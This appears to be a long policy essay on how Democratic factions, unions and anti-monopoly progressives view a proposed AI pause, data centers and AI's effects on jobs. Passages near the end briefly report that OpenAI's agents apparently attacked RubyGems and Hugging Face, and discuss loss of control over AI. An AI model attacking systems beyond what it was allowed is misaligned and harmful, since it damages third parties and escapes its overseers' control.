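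In its 2026 platform, *New Dems' American Promise*, the coalition asks Congress to proceed "incrementally" through transparency standards and model testing, "rather than imposing licensing and registration mandates or strictly regulating model development". It wants the law to punish harmful uses of AI, such as fraud, and leave the underlying tools alone.

The New Democrat Coalition's platform makes an exception for models that could be inherently threatening. It would let Congress decide case by case whether to restrict their development, and its only example is artificial general intelligence. The coalition wrote this exception in the summer of 2025 and kept it in 2026. The exception may already matter, since OpenAI's president has said that Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence. It is unclear whether the exception allows licensing, which the platform rejects in the preceding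 sentence. But a New Democrat who voted to restrict the development of such a model could fairly claim to be following the platform.

The platform also calls for "uniform federal standards", which in practice would likely mean preempting state laws, and this partly explains why some on the left distrust the coalition. It also proposes more computing power for universities and warns against rules that favor the biggest companies over smaller ones.

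On energy, the coalition follows the abundance program closely. It would speed up permits for the grid expansions that data centers need, offer a 30 percent tax credit for regionally important transmission lines, and set deadlines for agencies to begin reviewing projects that strengthen the grid. It suggests that Congress consider letting federal regulators alone decide where interstate lines go, which would take that power away from the states. Outside energy, it would drop "antiquated or duplicative regulations" on clinical trials.

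The New Democrat Coalition's tone on tech has changed in a year. In 2025 it complained that "tech bashing" had become "a poll-driven electoral strategy". The innovation section of its 2026 platform omits that line, and on the platform's opening page the coalition promises to "require data centers to pay for their own energy", which it did not call for in its 2025 agenda. It still praises the tech industry's "historically enlightened self-interest" on immigration, housing and climate.

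Senator Mark Warner is a moderate from Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state. In his July 2026 plan, *A Framework for America's AI Future*, he accepts the construction boom but objects to federal policies that subsidize projects whose costs fall on communities and taxpayers. He proposes a bill on disclosing data center tax breaks.

Abundance Democrats take much of their language from Third Way, a centrist Democratic think tank. In the Third Way memo *An AI Agenda for a New Era*, Sexton complained that Democrats had gone from the party of innovation to one of "skepticism and hostility". Semafor reported in *Left-leaning Third Way maps counter plan to Trump's AI agenda* that Third Way wanted to open federal land to data centers and use robots in parks. A more recent memo, *Tech Realism*, places Third Way between "Reckless Optimists", who oppose real oversight, and "Reactionary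 Pessimists", who want a ban or an indefinite pause.

Some supporters of growth consider Third Way's plan too timid. In the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), Castro wrote that it covered managing AI's risks and cushioning workers but not spreading the technology's benefits. He proposed a national robotics strategy and a push to use AI in health care, education and transportation. Critics on the left think the abundance movement is too optimistic about technology. In *Don't Listen to Ezra Klein* (2025), Yauch-Lewis warned that abundance had "always included a healthy dose of techno-optimism" and urged Democrats to end their close ties to the big technology companies.

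### Two governors change course on data centers

Governors have had to apply these ideas to actual data centers, and two of the best known have changed course. In June 2025, Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania celebrated Amazon's plan to spend at least $20 billion on data center campuses in his state. He had also made faster permits one of his main selling points to business. By August 2026, his administration was attacking "irresponsible" data centers, according to *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* (Holly Otterbein and Alex Thompson, 2026).

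Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois went further by revoking tax breaks for data centers. He had signed the law that created them in 2019. It exempted large data centers from sales taxes on their equipment if the company invested at least $250 million and created at least 20 jobs. Otterbein and her colleague call both governors' moves "stark reversals".

These reversals of policy toward the industry fit the abundance argument better than they seem to. Klein and Thompson object to rules that stop people from building useful things. Withdrawing a subsidy doesn't stop anyone from building, and a company that still expects to profit can pay the tax and go ahead. Shapiro's reported complaint is about irresponsible projects, which leaves room for responsible ones. A moratorium, by contrast, would block even a company that supplied its own power and asked for no public money.

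The political reason for the change is that 71 percent of Americans oppose building data centers. But Democratic governors Maura Healey of Massachusetts and Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan have pushed back against blanket opposition, as have building trades unions that want the construction work.

### What a pause would cost

The wing's best argument against a pause is that it would delay benefits to people alive now. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) defended faster AI largely on the ground that it would bring billions of living people better medicine and more prosperity. Cancer kills about 600,000 Americans a year. If AI led to treatments that prevented a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 60,000 more deaths, which is more than die on US roads in a year.

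That calculation depends on the doubtful assumption that a year's pause in building better models would delay medical progress by a year. New drugs spend years in clinical trials, and faster AI progress does little for a drug whose trial is still enrolling patients. The New Democrats themselves propose streamlining trials to ease this bottleneck. Some of the most useful scientific AI is also small. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed well under a thousandth of the computation that would trigger the Sanders–Casar pause. It also depended on a public protein database dating from the 1970s, which Klein cites in arguing for more public data. The bill's list of dangerous traits could be a bigger problem for medicine than its computing threshold, because a system that designs proteins might also help someone design a biological weapon.

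The economic argument is similar but broader. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. Most later technologies depended on electricity. According to the essay, simple growth models predict that AI able to replace human labor would make the economy grow at least ten times as fast.

Nothing like that has happened yet. For now, people who credit AI with growth mostly point to construction, and Yglesias cited the common observation that building data centers accounts for a very large share of recent GDP growth. Stopping construction would probably reduce GDP by less than that share suggests. Yglesias criticized people who subtract data centers from GDP growth and conclude that the economy would be that much smaller without them, because the electricians, steel and savings would mostly go into something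 else. The adjustment could still be painful if investors lost a lot of money at once. Over a longer period, the growth case against a pause depends on gains that have yet to arrive.

Economists disagree widely about how big those gains will be. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.66 percent over ten years. Models have improved so much since then that his figure is probably too low, but it serves as a lower bound. If a pause delayed all of AI's benefits by two years, output on Acemoglu's estimate would be about 0.13 percent lower than otherwise for most of a decade, or roughly $40 billion a year. If AI instead raised annual growth from 2 percent to 20 percent, a two-year delay would leave output 28 percent lower for as long as the boom lasted. Both figures overstate the cost of a pause, because companies could keep finding uses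 for most of the models they already had.

The usual reply is that a catastrophe would reduce growth more than a delay would, but the strength of that reply depends on the same estimates. If only lost output counts, and extinction means losing all of it, then under the low estimate a pause would break even by cutting the chance of extinction by little more than a tenth of a percentage point. Under the high estimate, it would have to cut the chance by 28 points, more than the entire 10 to 20 percent risk that Hinton sees. This case for a pause is strongest for people who believe that AI will do little for the economy and could still kill everyone, but few people believe both.

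Lost output is a poor measure of the harm of extinction, however, because becoming eight times as rich instead of ten times as rich is a small loss compared with dying. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, studied this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) and found that the acceptable risk falls sharply if extra income matters less and less to people as they get richer. It rises again if AI would also help people live much longer, because people would then die sooner without it. Delayed cures are therefore a better argument for the abundance wing than delayed income. All of these calculations assume that a pause would reduce the danger. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, questioned a version of that assumption when he asked what would come after a pause.

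Abundance Democrats also worry that a pause would not end on time. Their program targets rules that have outlived their purpose, and nuclear power is a favorite example. Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1974, and no power reactor first proposed after its creation entered service until 2023. Part of the reason is high construction costs, and part is that the commission was held responsible for accidents but got little credit for clean electricity. Buttigieg and Khanna both hold up nuclear regulation as a model for AI, which does little to reassure abundance Democrats. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the pause would last until a new department was staffed and had written its rules, and its officials would face the same incentives. Kokotajlo's plan openly allows the pause to continue indefinitely if nobody has learned to make AI safe.

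The history of nuclear power also supports the case for delay. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident killed nobody, but it increased public opposition to nuclear power, and American utilities did not order another reactor for about three decades. Orders had already been falling, so the accident was not the only cause. Still, even for people who want AI to spread quickly, a short delay could be worthwhile if it prevented a similar accident, because voters who already do not want data centers nearby could impose a much longer one.

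## Unions and the fear of lost jobs

The building trades unions that want to build data centers belong to the same federation, the AFL-CIO, as unions of nurses, teachers and actors, many of whom expect AI to take work away from them. The AFL-CIO had 65 member unions and nearly 15 million workers in 2026. Its leaders criticize AI companies about as harshly as Sanders does, but they mainly want a say in how employers use the companies' models. They have not asked the government to stop the companies from developing better ones.

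The AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out eight principles, including stronger bargaining rights and protection against discrimination by algorithms. In June 2026, delegates to the federation's convention in Minneapolis adopted the same eight principles in *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow* (2026), a long resolution on the economy, and promised to campaign for worker protections in every state. The convention also set a goal of endorsing only candidates who support collective bargaining. North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention* lists no similar requirement for candidates on AI.

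### The demands in one hospital

Imagine a hospital that wants software to schedule its nurses, warn them when a patient is getting worse, and do the billing.

The AFL-CIO's first demand is that the hospital negotiate with its unions before installing the software. Federal law already makes private employers bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but they often treat the choice of technology as management's business and discuss only its effects. If the choice were also open to bargaining, nurses could reject the scheduling system, or accept it in return for a minimum number of nurses on each shift. Some nurses have won contracts that forbid hospitals to use AI to replace their clinical judgment, according to *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a fact sheet from National Nurses United, the country's largest nurses' union.

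Public employees have a harder time bargaining over AI because many state and local governments claim a right to choose technology without negotiating. In August, delegates of AFSCME, the main union of state and local government workers, resolved to insist that AI be a mandatory subject of bargaining. AFSCME's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026) also opposes letting AI decide anyone's legal rights, such as whether a family qualifies for benefits.

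Under a 1988 federal law, an employer with at least 100 workers must give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, which generally means 50 or more people at one site. A hospital that replaced 12 billing clerks with software would not have to give them notice under this law. The AFL-CIO wants workers to get notice whenever AI leads to "a reduction in jobs or job functions", along with income support and retraining, but it does not specify how many days' notice they should get.

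The demands about automated management would affect the nurses who stay. If the software rated a nurse as slow and recommended discipline, a person would have to review the decision, and the nurse could appeal without fear of retaliation. The hospital would have to tell its staff what data it collected about them and get their consent. If the software rated a patient as stable and the nurse at the bedside disagreed, the nurse could overrule it without being punished.

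Bomey (2026) reported in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* that Teamsters president Sean O'Brien is campaigning to keep robotaxis and self-driving trucks off the road unless a human "safety operator" is on board. The rule would protect the public as long as people drive better than the software or catch its mistakes, but after that it would mostly protect drivers' jobs. Chris Urmson, who runs the self-driving truck company Aurora, already argues that trucking is too dangerous to be worth preserving for human drivers.

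Finally, a state might require every hospital, with or without a union, to have a person make decisions about care. Unions want Congress to leave such laws alone, which is also why the AFL-CIO opposed the Trahan–Obernolte draft. Union contracts would survive federal preemption, but most workers don't have one. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) gives the unionized share of private-sector workers outside construction as 5.9 percent. In the spring of 2026, the AFL-CIO joined the teachers', service workers' and communications workers' unions in a letter asking Congress to make federal AI law "a floor, not a ceiling". Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) lists the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, among the signers. The unions'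 letter did not ask for a pause.

Nearly all of these rules would bind the hospital and leave the company that trained the model free to train a better one. Unions have power over employers because their members can bargain with them and strike against them, but a nurse in Ohio doesn't work for Anthropic. Several of the AFL-CIO's principles do go beyond the workplace. They would make AI companies liable when their systems harm workers or the public, punish the use of AI to undermine democracy, and give unions a role in publicly funded AI research. Another would require companies to get consent and pay before training AI on creative works, which could slow them down considerably if they had to license millions of books and films. That rule would restrict the training data but set no limit on how capable a model may become. The June resolution says workers should decide "how and whether" companies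 develop AI, but none of its specific demands would let workers stop a company from developing it.

Critics think the demands already go too far. In a statement published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Rob Atkinson, then president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argued that limiting AI-driven productivity would "only lead to slower wage and economic growth". He gave elevator operator and gas station attendant as examples of jobs that society was better off losing. He wanted unions to push for better programs for displaced workers, which the AFL-CIO also does. The two sides disagree over whether workers should be able to delay or refuse a technology before it displaces them.

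### Who gains from data centers

The AI boom has given construction unions a lot of work. In *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026), local union leaders say data centers provide at least 40 percent of their members' hours around Columbus, Ohio, and at least half of the hours of one electricians' local around Washington, D.C. A boilermakers' local in southwestern Pennsylvania that had recruited no apprentices for four years was putting together a class of more than 200 because data centers need power plants.

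The national number of data center construction jobs is harder to establish. Data centers account for 2.3 percent of U.S. construction spending. If they need as many workers per dollar as other projects, they provide about 190,000 of the country's 8.3 million construction jobs. A trade association's survey suggests that unions do roughly a third of the work, which would mean a little over 60,000 union jobs, not counting those at power plants. That is far fewer than the nearly 2 million members of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), but the construction workers already have these jobs, while teachers can only guess what they might lose to AI.

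Building trades unions have protected this work by making agreements with the AI industry. In March, their umbrella organization, North America's Building Trades Unions, announced partnerships with OpenAI, Meta and the investment firm BlackRock. In April, it signed a labor agreement with OpenAI and Oracle for a large data center campus in Michigan. About 700 union tradespeople were already on the site, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026).

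In September, the unions representing electricians, plumbers, ironworkers, insulators and sheet metal workers joined OpenAI, SoftBank, Blackstone and a data center operator it owns in a multimillion-dollar campaign across seven states. The campaign aims to head off moratoriums by agreeing on standards for data centers with state and local officials (Nichols, 2026, *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*).

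Union support matters to Democrats in state legislatures. Unions lobbied against a statewide moratorium in Maine, which the governor vetoed, and against an attempt to end Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers. In Pennsylvania, state senator Katie Muth told Levy that fellow Democrats were reluctant to support her data center regulations because unions backed a competing bill she considered weaker.

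Mark McManus, the president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, said that if his members refused to build data centers, "the data centers would still be getting built." He is probably right, since non-union contractors do most of the work. But this is an argument against a boycott by one union. A legal moratorium would stop non-union contractors too, so union members would lose work because the data centers weren't being built, not because competitors were building them.

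Some labor organizers think the building trades could hurt themselves by supporting data centers. Stephen Lerner, who led the Justice for Janitors campaign, argued in Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026) that big projects can weaken construction unions. The unionized share of construction workers has fallen from about 80 percent at the end of World War II to 11 percent now. When Washington built its subway in the 1970s and 1980s, Lerner wrote, the project absorbed the union workers and left smaller jobs to non-union firms, which then kept that work. The same could happen when the data center boom ends. That risk gives unions a reason to organize the rest of the industry, but only a weak one to turn down the best-paid work available.

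### Who expects to lose

Many other unions see AI mainly as a threat. Nurses complain that hospitals use it to cut staffing, and public employees say governments use it as an excuse to eliminate jobs. Performers fear that studios will replace them with digital copies. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, chief negotiator of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, said its contracts require consent and fair pay for digital replicas, as well as notice and bargaining over "synthetics", or artificial performers. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* noted that these terms matter most to performers who could not negotiate them alone.

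Even some white-collar unions have made agreements with AI companies. In 2025 the AFT announced a $23 million academy to train teachers to use AI, with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The AFL-CIO has had a partnership with Microsoft since 2023. Both organizations have been willing to negotiate with the companies, though neither is neutral about AI.

No one has yet asked the unions to vote on a pause, but the two sides of the labor movement clashed in November over the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a bill in Congress to speed up permits, including for data centers on public land. The building trades strongly support it. *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the West Coast dockworkers' union, which has more than 40,000 members, and the 50,000-member Association of Flight Attendants wrote to oppose it. National Nurses United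 and the National Education Association also oppose the bill.

### Which unions have endorsed a halt

No national union appears to have endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. The supporters Cappelletti described at its unveiling were AI company employees and experts, and Sanders's office quoted no union leader in its September 3 announcement.

At least two national unions, National Nurses United and the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), have endorsed the data center moratorium. The nurses' union asks every member of Congress to cosponsor it and describes it as a way to "enact a pause on A.I. development". That puts the union closer than any other large union to supporting the policy Sanders now wants, although the moratorium would slow AI development only indirectly. AAUP president Todd Wolfson called the expansion of data centers a democratic crisis as well as an environmental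 one, and the association complained that universities sign expensive AI contracts without knowing what the software is for.

The flight attendants' president, Sara Nelson, wants to "slow down and have some regulation in place", but by June her union had not formally endorsed the bill. In April she had appeared with Sanders at a press conference where he called for a moratorium. The leaders of the AFL-CIO, the United Auto Workers (UAW), the AFT and the NEA were there too, according to *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*, published by Sanders' office. But Bloomberg Law found that only the nurses and the flight attendants had explicitly supported a slowdown.

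Other labor leaders declined to back a moratorium. Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, said of the April event, "We did not call for the moratorium," and deferred to the AFL-CIO, even though the professors' association belongs to her union. In May the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers urged its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any ban on data center construction. In June a Semafor reporter suggested to Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest labor federation, that she would not support a moratorium. She agreed, answering, "No." The moratorium is one of Sanders's main AI proposals, and Shuler was also skeptical of another, which Trump had suggested too, for the government to take equity in AI companies.

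Those who refused to back the moratorium probably did so out of solidarity within the federation, because it would put building trades members out of work. Unions can demand safety rules without the building trades' permission. Alarm about AI does not explain who refused. In September, Weingarten said that warnings of rogue AI agents wiping out humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction", according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says 'AI safety must be the priority'*. A year earlier, Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's labor federation, had called unregulated AI an existential threat to humanity in an AFL-CIO press release. Chrissy Lynch, Gonzalez's counterpart in Massachusetts, criticized Governor Newsom for ordering more research when workers needed action. But Lynch also opposed the moratorium, telling Axios that "we can build data centers responsibly" (*Unions prepare for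 battle over AI in 2028 elections*, 2026).

### How many jobs AI has taken so far

In October 2025, Sanders's staff on the Senate committee that handles labor estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, or about 60 percent of all jobs. This is the largest estimate in the debate. The staff gave ChatGPT federal descriptions of the work in each occupation and asked it how much of that work machines could do. By this method, they estimated that 89 percent of fast food and counter workers could be replaced, along with 64 percent of accountants, 47 percent of truck drivers and 40 percent of registered nurses.

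This is a chatbot's opinion about what machines might be able to do, so it is poor evidence of whether employers will replace workers. A restaurant may keep its cashiers because kiosks cost too much or customers dislike them. The method also leaves out new jobs. National Nurses United says AI systems are "nowhere near" being able to replicate nurses' expertise, which conflicts with the figure for nursing, but it fears that hospitals will replace nurses anyway.

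AI executives have made similar predictions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20 percent within five years. The effects measured so far are much smaller and are concentrated among young workers.

The best-known evidence of harm is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford. They used payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for millions of workers, to track employment by age and occupation. From late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed work, even after adjusting for changes at each employer. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar decline. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard found a matching pattern in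 data on 285,000 American companies. Companies that adopted generative AI came to employ fewer junior workers than companies that did not, mostly because they hired fewer rather than fired more.

Other researchers looked for a wider effect and didn't find one. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale and the Brookings Institution found that Americans had moved between types of work only slightly faster after ChatGPT's release than after the arrival of computers and the internet, and that some of this shift had begun before ChatGPT. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3 percent of their time, but the economists ruled out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 1 percent. Most Danish workers belong to unions, however, and their employers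 may have been slower to cut jobs than American ones.

Two studies from early 2026 are also fairly reassuring. In *Firm Data on AI*, a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, more than 80 percent said AI had not affected employment or productivity in the previous three years. The executives expected it to reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the next three. Economists at Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, though they saw tentative signs that hiring of young people had slowed.

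These findings are compatible. If 3 million people in their early twenties work in the most exposed occupations, a 13 percent drop would eliminate about 400,000 jobs. That would be a serious problem for recent graduates, but it is only a quarter of a percent of American employment and would be hard to see in national figures. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology may also account for part of the drop.

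All of this research describes models that are now out of date, and none of it covers the agents that companies released in the second half of 2026, which can do much longer tasks without help. The studies are good evidence that AI has not yet caused mass unemployment, but weak evidence about how it will affect jobs in the next few years.

Announced layoffs are no better a guide. The consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 job cuts in 2025 that American employers blamed on AI, less than 5 percent of all the cuts they announced. Employers might prefer to blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, because it sounds better than falling sales. Mills Rodrigo (2026) noted in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that employers already use AI to justify cutting labor costs, whether or not it can replace people. Other employers may keep quiet about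 AI to avoid bad publicity.

### Counting layoffs, shortening the week and taxing automation

Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025 to get better data on how AI affects jobs. It would make large companies and federal agencies report to the Department of Labor every quarter on how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled because of it. The unfilled vacancies matter because the best evidence of harm so far concerns young people whom companies never hired. A rule on layoff notices would not help them, and they usually have no union.

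The weakness of the Warner–Hawley bill is that companies would decide which job cuts were due to AI. Since March 2025, New York's layoff notice form has similarly asked employers whether automation was a cause. Bloomberg reported in early 2026 that none of the about 160 companies that had filed notices had said yes. Congress has not passed the bill. If it doesn't do so by early January, the bill will expire and the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

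Sanders wants workers to take some of AI's benefits as free time. His Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act, introduced in March 2024, would have lowered the standard week from 40 hours to 32 over four years, without a loss of pay, by requiring overtime pay after 32 hours. It expired with that Congress. The UAW had asked Detroit's carmakers for a 32-hour week during its 2023 strike and did not get one. Giving workers the same weekly pay for 32 hours instead of 40 raises the cost of each hour by 25 percent. The time savings in the Danish study, about 3 percent, would make up for roughly one of the eight hours lost each week. Better models may save more time, but a law that took effect before then would give employers another reason to replace people.

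Sen. Bernie Sanders's office also proposed giving workers seats on company boards and imposing a "robot tax" on corporations that replace workers with machines. Supporters of the tax can point out that an employer pays payroll tax on a clerk's wages but not on software that does the clerk's job. But officials would have to decide which machine replaced which worker, and a new company that had never employed clerks would presumably owe nothing.

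AFSCME wants to tax the AI industry and spend the money on retraining and support for displaced workers. PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) reported that some Democrats had suggested taxes on AI companies, and that Mallory McMorrow, then running for the Senate in Michigan, had proposed one on companies that use AI. None of these taxes has become federal law.

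The unions' older priority is the PRO Act, which would make it easier for workers to organize and bargain. The House passed it in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate did not. The AFL-CIO treats it as part of its AI program, because without a union most workers have nobody to bargain over AI for them. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a brief produced with the AFL-CIO's technology institute, makes the same case. Under current Senate rules, the bill would need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, four more than Democrats will have.

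### What unions would gain or lose from a pause

A pause on training would do little to limit employers' use of existing AI. Hospitals could still buy scheduling software, and companies could still use current models in place of junior programmers. Most employers are years from fully using those models, so some displacement would continue during a pause. The AFL-CIO's demands would help with that displacement, which is one good reason to put them first.

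A pause would also take some work away from construction workers, though less than a moratorium would. Companies need data centers to run models as well as to train them, and the Sanders–Casar bill would not forbid building them. But investors are paying for many of these sites because they expect better models, and some would probably cancel projects if Congress stopped the next generation.

A pause would give unions time. A union contract often lasts three or four years, during which AI companies may release several generations of models, and negotiators cannot write sensible rules for systems that nobody has seen. If progress stopped for two years, unions and state legislatures could at least write rules for the AI that exists.

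The better labor argument for a pause is that AI could weaken the power to strike. Employers bargain because they need people to do the work. If a future model could do most office jobs, a strike by office workers would do their employers little harm, and the employers would have little reason to bargain. The AFL-CIO's agenda assumes that AI will change jobs and eliminate some, but that employers will still need most workers. Unions that doubt this have a reason to want a halt before the technology arrives, because they would have much less power to demand one afterward. Nelson, the flight attendants' president, came close to this view when she criticized the June resolution and said unions should do more than react to AI or add "labor provisions".

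Sanders and Casar have given unions little reason to endorse the September bill. Their summary of it leaves out the March moratorium's conditions on union jobs and displacement, so a union that endorsed the bill would risk a quarrel with the building trades without winning any of its own demands.

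## Anti-monopoly progressives and the power of AI companies

Anti-monopoly progressives are more concerned with the companies that sell AI, while unions mostly deal with the employers that buy it. These progressives believe too few companies control what everyone else needs: the chips, the cloud services that rent out computing power, the leading models, and the phones, search engines and office software through which most people reach those models. A company that dominates one of these markets can use its position to take over another. Its customers then have no alternative if it raises prices, copies their products or releases something dangerous.

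The movement's best-known enforcer is Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, until January 2025. In 2023 she said, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." The movement's leading senator is Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts. In April 2025 she and Ron Wyden of Oregon questioned Google and Microsoft about their partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI, which the senators feared were a way around antitrust law. That November, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might backstop the company's borrowing, then took the remark back. Warren pressed the White House about a possible bailout.

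Think tanks supply much of the detail. The Open Markets Institute has argued for treating cloud computing like a utility that must serve all customers on equal terms. Its November 2026 report, *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, warns that AI agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies. For example, whoever controls a person's shopping agent can decide which shops that person hears about. The AI Now Institute, whose two directors advised Khan's FTC, argued in 2023 that companies should have to show that their systems do no harm, instead of leaving the public to prove harm afterward.

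Most anti-monopoly progressives would sue monopolists and break some of them up. They would also stop companies that rent out computing power from competing with their customers, make developers liable for the damage their systems cause, enforce consumer protection law, and refuse to bail out AI companies that fail. None of these measures limits how capable a model may become.

### From chip maker to model developer

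In November 2025, three of the companies that worry this wing made a deal. Nvidia designs most of the chips for advanced AI. Microsoft buys those chips in huge numbers and rents them out through its cloud service, Azure. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Azure, while Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion. If both invest the full amount, their $15 billion could cover half of Anthropic's bill, and Microsoft would pass some of it back to Nvidia by buying more chips.

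Each company had a sensible reason to sign. Anthropic needed computing power, and the other two wanted a large customer. But Microsoft also owned roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, and sold its own AI assistant. Amazon and Google, the other two big American cloud companies, owned parts of Anthropic too. A new developer would therefore have to rent computing power from a company with a stake in its competitors. And if AI earns less than investors expect, all these companies will lose money at once, making it more tempting for the government to bail them out.

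In Khan's last days as chair, FTC staff published a study of earlier deals of this kind, which Microsoft had made with OpenAI and which Amazon and Google had each made with Anthropic. The staff found that the developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud services, and that the deals could give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information. Khan said that such partnerships could lock developers in. The study did not conclude that any of the deals broke the law.

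Antitrust law could apply at several points in the AI supply chain. Having a monopoly is legal, but the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids companies to get or keep one by shutting out rivals. The government would have a case against Nvidia if, for example, the company punished customers for buying another company's chips. It might have one against Microsoft if Microsoft made customers take its AI to get its cloud service. The Clayton Act of 1914 covers investments in AI companies, because it bars a company from buying even part of another if the purchase may substantially lessen competition. It exempts purely passive investments, so whether it applied would depend largely on what rights came with the shares. It also limits when a person can sit on the boards of competing companies. Microsoft gave up its nonvoting seat on OpenAI's board in 2024 while regulators were examining the companies' partnership.

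An antitrust case has already limited how Google can distribute its AI app, Gemini. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. At first it also asked that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, but it dropped that request after Anthropic objected. In September 2025 the judge let Google keep Chrome and forbade exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or Gemini. Nidhi Hegde of the American Economic Liberties Project, another anti-monopoly group, criticized the ruling as too lenient, comparing it to sentencing a bank robber to write a thank-you note.

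The case had taken almost five years to get that far, before appeals. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) cites METR's estimate that the length of the software tasks AI can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that pace, that length would double about 15 times during a case as long as Google's. Antitrust suits can still change who profits from AI, but they are a poor way to deal with a danger that might arrive next year.

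### The case against panic

Wimbish and Dayen published their attack on congressional Democrats a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. They called mass panic the "most hostile setting for sound public policy" and said the news had fed it. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, had put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10 percent, and OpenAI's agents had reportedly carried out a second attack, on the software service RubyGems. Meanwhile, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the biggest AI companies coordinate, and he told a television interviewer that the government and the public needed "a stake" in AI. Wimbish and Dayen took the remark about a stake as a request for taxpayers' money. They thought Democrats were frightened enough to give the industry favors they would normally refuse.

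Their alternative was to use existing laws, which already let the government take some AI systems off the market. Under Khan, the FTC made the company behind Weight Watchers destroy algorithms built on data it had illegally collected from children. It also banned the drugstore chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. If a developer falsely promised customers that it monitored its AI agents, the FTC could charge it with deception, and a company whose servers those agents attacked could sue for negligence.

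Existing law is much weaker against a loss of control over AI. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and nobody has suggested that anyone at OpenAI meant its agents to attack Hugging Face. A negligence suit comes after the damage, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth. Neither law gives an official the right to inspect a model before release. AI Now's proposal to put the burden of proof on developers would help more, but it would require a new law and is similar to the pre-release approval that safety-focused legislators want.

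The existing laws also depend on enforcement, and Trump's appointees will probably run the FTC and the Justice Department until January 2029. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue in the meantime, which gives this wing another reason to oppose preempting state AI laws.

### The companies' finances

Wimbish and Dayen also suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to slow down because they were burning through cash. The next day, Dayen's *Will an AI Slowdown Tank the Economy?* (2026) argued that less investment would suit the two developers but hurt Nvidia and the Wall Street firms that profit from the boom. A month later, his *The Week AI Blinked?* (2026) called AI an unprofitable business, even if the technology was fabulous. One example was Character.AI, a chatbot company with 12 million active users and exorbitant computing costs.

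AI companies might want to slow down together because doing so could make them profitable. Suppose two developers each take in $20 billion a year, and each spends $15 billion running its current models and $10 billion developing the next ones. Each loses $5 billion. If only one stops development, it saves money for a while but then loses customers to the other's better model. If both stop, each makes a $5 billion profit and neither loses customers.

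The facts fit this account only partly. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to go public. A company in that position doesn't need a slowdown to survive, although it might want one to protect its lead. OpenAI fits the account better, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed its public offering that month, citing safety. That was an odd choice for a company short of cash, unless it expected little enthusiasm from investors.

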